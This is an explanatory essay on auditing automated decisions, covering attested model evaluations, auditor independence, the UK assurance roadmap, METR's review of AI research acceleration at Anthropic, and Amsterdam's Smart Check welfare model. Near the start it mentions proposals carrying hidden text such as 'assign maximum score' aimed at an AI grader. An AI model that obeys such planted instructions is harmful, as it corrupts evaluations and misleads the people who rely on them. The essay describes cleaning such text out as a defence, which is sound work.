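1. The agency publishes fingerprints of the approved model, rubric, prompt and software in a public log, so it can't quietly change them later.
2. When a proposal arrives, the system takes a fingerprint of the original file. It then strips out hidden text and metadata, which might contain an instruction such as "assign maximum score", and takes a fingerprint of the cleaned version. A report lists anything suspicious.
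3. The chip measures what the sealed area has loaded and signs the result. An outside verifier compares this with the published fingerprints.
4. The model scores the cleaned proposal inside the sealed area, and the system signs the result before it leaves.
5. The signed package goes into a log that would reveal any later deletion or change.

Bicakci calls the package an "attested evaluation bundle". In symbols, the evidence E and the bundle B are:

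E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

B = E ∥ Sign(E)

H_orig and H_can are the fingerprints of the proposal before and after cleaning. H_I is the fingerprint of everything the model received, including the rubric, and H_O is the fingerprint of the model's output O, which contains the scores and reasons. M is the chip's measurement of the model and rubric, A is the signed attestation, and τ is a timestamp. The last line means that the bundle is the evidence with a signature attached.

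Suppose the researcher's proposal scored 61 and she suspects that an official lowered it from 71. If an official had, the altered output would not match H_O, and the signature check would fail. If the agency had used last year's rubric, M would not match the published fingerprints. If someone had swapped her file, H_orig would not match the fingerprint of her own copy. An appeal board could check all this without showing her the rubric.

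A missing page would be harder to detect. The cleaning happens outside the sealed area and normally changes the fingerprint, so a difference between H_orig and H_can doesn't show whether the system removed hidden text or her budget. An auditor would have to clean the original file again by the same rules and compare the results.

Bicakci acknowledges that none of this proves an evaluation fair or scientifically correct. A rubric that favoured famous universities would pass every check, and so would a model that had learned the same bias in training. The bundle records what the model produced, but not how much the panel relied on it. The scheme also depends on the chip manufacturer's signing keys and on whoever keeps the published fingerprints. If the agency keeps them, it has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci prefers an independent custodian.

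The proposed design has not been tested, and Bicakci recommends measuring how much extra computing it needs in real use. Bicakci is affiliated with a security consultancy, which may have an interest in this kind of technology. A stronger alternative, the *zero-knowledge proof*, would prove mathematically that the calculation was correct without revealing the model, but Bicakci considers it currently too slow for large language models.

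The link between an audit and a decision may be the most useful part for the loan applicant. Bicakci builds on earlier work on "attestable audits", which run safety tests in a sealed area so that outsiders can confirm which model the auditor tested. If the bank's software also attached the model's fingerprint to each score, the applicant's lawyer could check whether the version that scored her had passed the audit. The applicant would still need someone to establish whether the missed payments were hers.

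### When the client chooses and pays

Better access helps only if the auditor is willing to report what it finds. In an ordinary commercial audit, the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee, agrees the scope and often decides whether to publish. An auditor that reports an embarrassing fault may therefore lose next year's contract.

A company that can choose which audits to publish can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the bank's software is a borderline case, and each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of passing it. If the bank could commission five independent audits and publish only the best, its chance of getting at least one pass would be about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). The applicant would then see a genuine certificate but not the failed audits.

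Critics use the term *audit washing* for an audit that makes a company look accountable without exposing it to serious scrutiny. Even an accurate report can have this effect. An auditor might confirm that the bank's software approves men and women at similar rates. If the bank then advertises the software as "independently audited", a customer could reasonably assume that someone had also checked the accuracy of the credit files. In a more extreme case, a New York auditor tested hiring software with random scores, which could not have revealed bias.

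The charge is a little too easy to make, since every audit leaves something out. A narrow audit with clearly stated limits is still useful. Critics should reserve the term for cases where the company has claimed more than the auditor checked or has chosen the scope to avoid a known problem.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds the case of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then assesses them. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent quality review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry requirements could help it against less established competitors. Her example is still a good one, because a firm that finds fault with controls it helped design is criticising its own work.

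Four remedies come up often, and they address different parts of the problem:

- *Accreditation* of auditing firms can exclude the worst of them, but the client still chooses among the rest.
- *Professional registration* applies to individuals. An auditor who could be struck off has something to lose by signing a bad report, provided that someone investigates complaints.
- *Public appointment* means that a regulator assigns the auditor and the company pays a fee into a common fund. The bank could no longer shop for a favourable result.
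- *Auditor liability* lets people who suffer from a negligent report claim compensation. Auditors might respond by promising less, and the law would have to cover an applicant who never read the report.

Public appointment of auditors deals most directly with the conflict of interest, but it requires a regulator that can tell a good auditor from a bad one. New York's enforcement agency has said it is expert in neither AI nor discrimination. The remedies work better together, because accreditation or registration could give such a regulator a list of auditors to choose from.

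### The UK's plan to check the checkers

The UK's September 2025 roadmap takes up the first two remedies. It values the country's AI assurance market at about £1 billion in 2024 and expects it to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI come down. The plan is partly industrial policy, because the government wants assurance to make businesses confident enough to use AI.

The roadmap identifies four barriers. The first is *quality*, because buyers can't easily tell whether an assurance service is any good. When the roadmap appeared, none of the existing certifications in AI assurance skills came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The second is *skills*. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors have to judge effects on society as well as technical compliance, and that firms mostly train them in-house. The third is *access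 to information*, and the fourth is a lack of *innovation*, which is a problem because testing methods have to keep up with AI systems.

The government compared three ways to improve quality:

| Model | Who or what gets approval | The government's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individual assurance practitioners | It needs training and qualifications that don't yet exist |
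| Process certification | A method, such as a particular kind of bias audit | Standards are new, and approval can be slow, expensive and hard to update |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Few standards exist to assess firms against |

It chose professionalisation first because it judged the market too immature for the other two. As an example of slow certification, it cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, where the process took six months to a year on average and cost so much that many firms opted out. It also expects people to move into AI assurance from fields with established training, such as cybersecurity and internal audit.

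The order makes sense, because methods change faster than the need for competent people. But professionalisation will take a long time to affect anyone outside the industry. A consortium of professional and standards bodies will first prepare a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information auditors need. Certification or registration of auditors would come later, and the code will have limited force until someone can remove an auditor who breaks it. The code was due in the consortium's first year, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods was due to open for applications in spring 2026.

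The roadmap does not cover certification of AI products. The auditor of the bank's software might one day hold a government-backed qualification, but the plan would not require the software itself to pass any assessment. The four barriers also don't include the auditor's dependence on the client. A qualification would put the auditor in a better position, but the bank could still replace them.

### Six companies promise to hire auditors

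The companies that build the most powerful AI systems are now testing whether outside audits can work under voluntary rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

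- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological or chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

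The Accord covers dangers quite different from a wrongly refused loan, but its auditing arrangement resembles the bank's. The company hires the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Desai notes that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Mascellino reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

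The first deadlines were set on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to announce by the same date how they will introduce their internal controls. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

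The companies can therefore choose their auditors a month before they must settle the standards for the controls those auditors will assess. This could help if the auditors expose weak standards early, but it could also let a company write standards that it knows its auditor will find easy to approve. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

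### What METR saw at Anthropic

One of the six companies had already given outsiders access. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models and assesses the risk that their developers lose control of them. It has smaller conflicts of interest than a commercial auditor because it is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies and depends on them for access.

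In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant, because some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so outside evaluators would see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and evaluators can't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

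The largest published test of this idea so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. METR, which took no payment, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and drew on some fifteen interviews and internal data on tests, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

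*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultancy's commentary, reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. This was outside-the-box access without even queries to those models. It suited the question, because an auditor can't find out how fast a company's research is moving by sending prompts to its latest model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It also compared the company's public and private accounts of the acceleration. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered a higher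 figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but neither readers nor an auditor with only the published report could have told how close that estimate was to the threshold.

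Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the main assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

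These were better terms than METR had accepted before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the review was fairly light, based only on the company's internal report. METR had more secrets to protect in November because it had seen more, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been to its auditor.

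### What outsiders can infer from a verdict alone

An outsider who can't see the evidence has to judge the auditor instead, and the auditor's strictness matters more when the verdict is a pass than when it is a fail. Suppose 50 of 100 loan systems are sound and 50 are faulty. Two auditors each pass 45 of the sound systems, but the strict one also passes 5 of the faulty systems and the lenient one passes 30. Of the systems that pass, 90% are sound under the strict auditor and 60% under the lenient one. Of the systems that fail, 90% are faulty under the strict auditor and 80% under the lenient one.

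| Auditor | Of the systems that pass, how many are sound? | Of the systems that fail, how many are faulty? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Lenient | 45 of 75 (60%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

Half of the systems were sound to begin with, and a pass from the lenient auditor does little to raise those odds. A failure from either auditor is strong evidence, because an auditor who leans towards the client rarely fails a system without good reason. Outsiders can therefore trust a finding more when it is unwelcome to the client, even if they know nothing about the evidence.

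On this reasoning, METR's view that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold deserves considerable weight, but its view that the risks were low deserves weight only as far as readers trust METR's independence and competence. The finding about speed is harder to classify because it was awkward for Anthropic, which had reported less than a factor of 2, but customers and investors may be glad that the company's models are improving quickly.

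Outsiders can also look at the evidence that remains. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main estimate of the acceleration, based on test scores, was 1.9 times, but that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public figures are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and the confidence in "about twice" comes partly from material that readers can't see. METR acknowledged, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

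Even an honest auditor can misread evidence. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. If the evidence had been published, other experts could have proposed a better reading. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason in this case, because faster AI development is the risk METR was assessing. It would be a much weaker reason for a bank to hide the error rates of its loan software.

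A second evaluator with the same access would help, because outsiders could compare two independent judgements. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A public body with legal powers would help more, because the company could not decide what that body saw. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should want the full report and subpoena Anthropic.

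For loan software, a financial regulator could receive the complete audit while the public received a version that listed every omission. The regulator could also have the auditor trace a sample of refused applications back to their source data. This check might find that an applicant was refused because of two missed payments that belonged to somebody else, and the bank could then write to that applicant.

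## What happened when Amsterdam built a welfare-fraud model by the good-practice rules?

Amsterdam spent about four years on Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and did nearly everything that assurance guidance recommends. The city chose a readable model, tested it for bias, took outside advice, consulted benefit recipients, described the model in a public register and ran a short trial before deciding whether to keep it. Officials also gave journalists the code when they asked for it. The results appeared in June 2025, after the city had abandoned the model, in a technical analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and in a longer article produced with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare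 AI* (2025).

### What the city wanted

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each new welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may delay the applicant's money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures a city official gave journalists. Caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of cases, so out of 1,000 applicants they would send roughly 70 to investigators, who would find no wrongdoing by more than 35 of them.

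Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first reading of applications. The city wanted it to refer fewer people to investigators, flag them more accurately, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year. They also thought the model would help applicants, who have to repay any excess benefits. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable residents out of debt, and the city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Officials knew the risks because an algorithm had also been involved in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

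### How an application became "worth investigating"

Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, including her assets, whether she had claimed benefits before, and how many addresses she had on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which calculates each fact's contribution separately, adds the contributions and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.56 meant the application was "worth investigating".

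Suppose a woman's total starts at −0.2 (all the numbers here are invented). Several past addresses add 0.4, an earlier benefit claim adds 0.3 and her assets subtract 0.1, which brings the total to 0.4. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−total) turns this into a score of 0.60, and the model flags her. Without the addresses, her total would be 0 and her score 0.50, and the model would not flag her. An official could tell her that the addresses made the difference, but could not explain why they should suggest a faulty application rather than a series of short lets.

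The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It admitted that deciding what had been worth investigating was partly subjective, so any prejudice among past investigators could end up in the model. The cases were also unrepresentative, because more than half were labelled "worth investigating", while caseworkers normally flagged 7 per cent of applications. A model trained on such a sample can easily overestimate how many applications need investigating.

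An applicant could look up the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* in machine translation. It lists the kinds of data involved: address, housing, earlier benefits, assets and income. It also explains that after a flag, one enforcement employee checks whether the case merits investigation, a second investigates, and a third employee, from the department that pays benefits, makes the decision.

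The entry doesn't give the threshold or the weight of each fact, and it doesn't mention telling an applicant that the model had flagged her. It also says there was no automated decision-making, so the city could have argued that she had no right under the GDPR to an explanation of the model's logic. Officials could have given her a good reason for the flag, but the entry contains no commitment to do so.

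### Four ways to measure fairness

A wrongful flag, or *false positive*, is one that falls on an application with nothing worth investigating. There are several ways to compare wrongful flags between groups, and Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
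| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the third measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is defensible, but it made the gap look smaller than it was for people who had done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants fared about 1.3 times as badly as Dutch applicants by the city's measure, and 1.7 times as badly by the last one.

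A model usually can't satisfy all of these measures at once. The share of a group that the model flags wrongly is the share it flags multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. For non-Dutch applicants, that is 0.530 × 0.333 = 0.177. If the city had kept flagging 53 per cent of them but cut wrongful flags to the Dutch level of 13.7 per cent, only 25.8 per cent of the flags could have been wrong, against 39.6 per cent for Dutch applicants. A flag would then have been much stronger evidence against a non-Dutch applicant than against a Dutch one. The city could instead have flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants, but it would probably have missed more of their faulty applications.

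### Correcting one bias

In May 2022 the city ran the original model on recent applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's pattern.

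To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more weight to their applications that were in order. It did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. This weakened the link between having a non-Western nationality and being "worth investigating", even though nationality was not among the 15 inputs.

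After this *reweighting*, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model had wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't cover whether applicants had children.

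Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised the related objection that equal treatment of migrants as a whole doesn't guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. Each narrower group also contains fewer people to test the model on.

### The advisers approved and the recipients objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not approve it.

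Officials first presented the plan to the council in late 2021. They explained its purpose, data and bias analysis, and answered questions. This was a more serious attempt to involve affected people than the Carnegie Mellon pilots made, which interviewed nobody who needed housing. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It argued mainly that running every applicant's personal data through a model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to using age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

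The council had asked for no model at all, but the city removed age, reduced the number of inputs and carried on. On its openresearch.amsterdam project page, the city credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in developing the model, which is true of the inputs but not of the decision to continue.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may be right, but proportionality is an ordinary policy argument, and a bias test can't settle it. Even a model that made equally few mistakes about every group would have processed the data of about 970 honest applicants for every 30 fraudulent ones. The elected city council could have debated whether that was acceptable, but its members learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker,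 felt that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked.

### The pilot

The register dates the pilot from April to July 2023, though other accounts have it running into August. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias came back, mostly in the opposite direction:

| Comparison | Caseworkers | Original model in tests | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in the pilot |
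|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch | More wrongful flags for Dutch | 30% more likely for non-Dutch | About equal | More likely for Dutch |
| Women and men | More wrongful flags for women | 14% more likely for men | Still more likely for men | 22% more likely for women |
| Parents and others | Not examined | More likely for parents | More likely for parents, by a wider margin | More likely for parents |

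Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations, and that its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to lead investigators to a problem. But according to the city's evaluation, as summarised on openresearch.amsterdam, the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method and produced fewer false positives.

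The journalists' account is more convincing because they published their figures and the city's summary contains none. Their account also fits what one would expect from a model trained on a sample full of problem cases. But the comparison with caseworkers is weak in both accounts. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas according to the technical analysis, the model had fully replaced the old process, which left no caseworker results from the same months for comparison.

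The two sides disagree less about bias than they seem to. The city called its bias analysis inconclusive, and it may have been right, because there were so few applications. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men, out of equal numbers of female and male applicants. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often than men, but an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. So the pilot may have shown unequal results without showing whether they would continue over more applications.

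Outsiders can check this much only because of an unusual arrangement. Data protection law stopped the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement, to its authors' knowledge. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, but few of the auditors in New York got as close to the records of individual people.

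### The decision to stop

The team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to end the project, arguing that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He afterwards told the city council that he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". The council agreed with his decision in April 2024.

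The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry now lists the model as out of use. It still includes the promise of more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations, but not the pilot's results, so a resident who read only the entry might well wonder why the city stopped using the model. Neither the city's project page nor the journalists' articles report any apology or explanation to applicants whom the model wrongly flagged.

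### What benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions

The Participation Council may have been unusually hostile, or benefit recipients in general may see these systems differently from other people. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested this in three online studies with 3,249 people in the US and the UK, reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*.

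The first study involved 987 Americans, about a fifth of whom were claiming welfare. They compared a public servant who took eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI system that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more people. They rated their preference in each of 36 situations from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some participants answered for themselves, and others imagined being in the opposite group.

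On average, people accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants rated the AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept it by 6.4 points.

The second study had 1,462 British participants, about half of them on Universal Credit. The gap was similar, at 5.7 points. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though accurate guesses earned a small bonus. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were about right. There was no credible evidence that knowing claimants, or having claimed other benefits in the past, made non-claimants better at guessing. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

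Dong and colleagues also told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a human official. These participants believed this, but it made no statistically significant difference to their preferences (p = 0.21). The press release, Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), describes the effect as a slight increase in trust, which overstates the result a little. People may reasonably doubt that an appeal makes up for weeks without money. The study measured whether people liked the system, not whether appeals corrected its mistakes, so it doesn't show that appeals are useless.

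The choices were hypothetical, and the imagined AI decided claims, whereas Smart Check only selected people for investigation. The gap was also six points on a 100-point scale, which leaves many claimants who are as willing to accept AI as anyone else. The council's opposition therefore can't be assumed to reflect the views of all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. But the study is good evidence that officials should ask recipients what they want, because well-meaning outsiders tend to guess wrong.

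### Did assurance work?

The case for saying so is that Amsterdam looked for bias, told outsiders what it found, and stopped after 1,600 applications. Rotterdam told journalists that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model only after an investigation exposed the bias. Amsterdam's team also argued for another year of work and lost, which suggests that the pilot was a real test.

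Most of the assurance happened before the pilot and didn't stop the city from going ahead. The first bias test revealed a serious problem, but the reweighted model passed, Deloitte and the data protection bodies gave their approval, and the city overrode the Participation Council's advice to stop. A live trial and a politician willing to act on uncertain results protected applicants. A city that had relied on the earlier tests and approvals could have kept the model for years.

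Critics such as de Zwart object to the task itself, because they think a city shouldn't use other people's past behaviour to decide whom to suspect. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues more narrowly, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because it can only be established after it has happened. The arithmetic of the four measures partly supports her, but it applies to caseworkers too. One small pilot with a badly set threshold can't show that no model could do better than caseworkers. Raising the threshold would have produced fewer flags but might not have removed the bias.

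Stopping the model also didn't make the process fair. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, the city lists safeguards such as training and a second employee who checks every decision on an application. It also reports 301 complaints about how staff treated people from 2021 to 2023, and only four since 2020 whose recorded subject included the word "discrimination". The low number of discrimination complaints is weak reassurance, because an applicant can't tell from her own case that caseworkers wrongly flag women more often. The city should keep publishing wrongful flags by group for its caseworkers, as it once did for the model.

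The evidence suggests that Amsterdam's testing worked, late but before the model came into general use, while its consultation failed on the question that mattered most to the people consulted. They could change the model's inputs but not its purpose, and no test could settle whether that purpose was acceptable. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. The elected councillors should have voted on the council's advice of March 2022, with alternatives like that one to consider, about a year before the live pilot began.

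## When an automated decision does harm, who has to answer for it?

Amsterdam commissioned, ran and stopped Smart Check itself, so residents knew whom to hold responsible. Most automated decisions involve more organisations. The woman whose bank refused her a loan had somebody else's two missed payments on her file. A credit agency supplied the file, a software company wrote the scoring formula, the bank set the pass mark at 50 points, a clerk followed the score, and an auditor had approved the software.

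The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of *many hands* in a 1996 essay on accountability in computerised societies. On her account, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Both conditions become hard to establish when many people contribute to a system. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the idea to machine learning.

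Causation doesn't settle who should answer for the refusal, because any one of the four parties could have prevented it. The applicant scored 42, and the pass mark was 50. With the right file she would have scored 62. If the software company had taken off 5 points for each missed payment instead of 10, she would have scored 52. If the bank had set the pass mark at 40, her 42 would have been enough. The clerk could also have telephoned her. Each party can therefore truthfully point out that the other three could have prevented the refusal. Only fault distinguishes them, since a pass mark of 50 may be reasonable but putting one customer's debts on another customer's file is not.

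Nissenbaum identified three other barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes the first excuse more plausible. A developer who promises that a skin cancer detector will be right 94 per cent of the time can describe any particular mistake as one of the expected 6 per cent.

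Companies in the chain may also know little about each other's work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers often keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and may not know they have created a risk. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a related tendency for each company to take responsibility only for the component it controls, which can leave nobody responsible for faults that arise when components are combined.

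*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while keeping the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible. That seems right, provided that the person harmed gets a remedy before the parties divide responsibility. The applicant knows the bank and may never have heard of the others, so she should be able to get her remedy from the bank, which can then recover the cost from the credit agency.

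### Reconstructing one refusal

To find out what went wrong, somebody would have to put together records from several places:

| Question | Record that would answer it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose missed payments were they? | The original report of the missed payments, and the details used to match it to her | Credit agency |
| What did the software receive? | A dated copy of the data about her | Bank |
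| Which software scored her? | The version, the formula, the pass mark and a log of changes | Software company and bank |
| How did the score become a refusal? | The output, any rules applied afterwards, and the clerk's notes | Bank |
| What did the bank tell her? | The letter, and how the bank chose the reasons in it | Bank |
| Had anyone checked this version? | The audit report, with the version tested and any warnings | Auditor and its client |
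| What happened when she complained? | Who looked into it, what they consulted and what they decided | Bank |

Suppose the bank has kept all the records in its own column. They show two missed payments, a score of 42 and a clerk who followed the rules, so the refusal looks correct. Only the credit agency's matching record reveals the mistake.

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) write that companies using AI services in ordinary business software commonly log the inputs and outputs, but often fail to log the model version, the thresholds, the documents the system retrieved or the processing that followed. If the supplier has since replaced the model, it can be impossible to establish which configuration produced a disputed result.

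Language models add another gap in accountability. Each company in the supply chain can give the model standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, that change its answers. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that companies further along the chain often can't see instructions that others have added. It uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its own supply chain. A bank could therefore disclose, in good faith, every instruction it can see and still omit the one that led to the harm.

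The bank can deal with much of this through contracts that require suppliers to keep the relevant records for as long as a customer can bring a claim. An assessor could test this with little effort by choosing a refusal from a year ago and asking the bank to reconstruct the decision. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harms through reused models an addressable technical challenge, which suggests that companies that fail to do it have often chosen not to.

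### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it, to score applications by the risk that they were inaccurate. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and non-citizens received higher scores, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Officials reviewed high-scoring applications by hand but could not see why the model had picked them.

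The model only influenced whom the authority examined. Much of the damage came afterwards, because the authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who couldn't prove she had paid her own share of the childcare costs could lose the whole benefit, so a gap of a few hundred euros could lead to a demand for tens of thousands. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

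Blaming the Dutch benefits scandal mainly on an algorithm is misleading. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, who in 2012 received a demand to repay benefit going back to 2008. The model came into use a year after that demand. A good audit would have found that the model used nationality as an input, which was reason enough to stop it, but would have left in place the rule that ruined people.

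The authority sent parents letters asking for missing documents without saying which ones, and parents who requested their files received pages of blacked-out text. With so little explanation, they could hardly rebut the accusation against them.

Several checks all failed for years. Parents could object and go to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, concluded in a memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for some of the same parents in August 2017, but an ombudsman can't order a payment.

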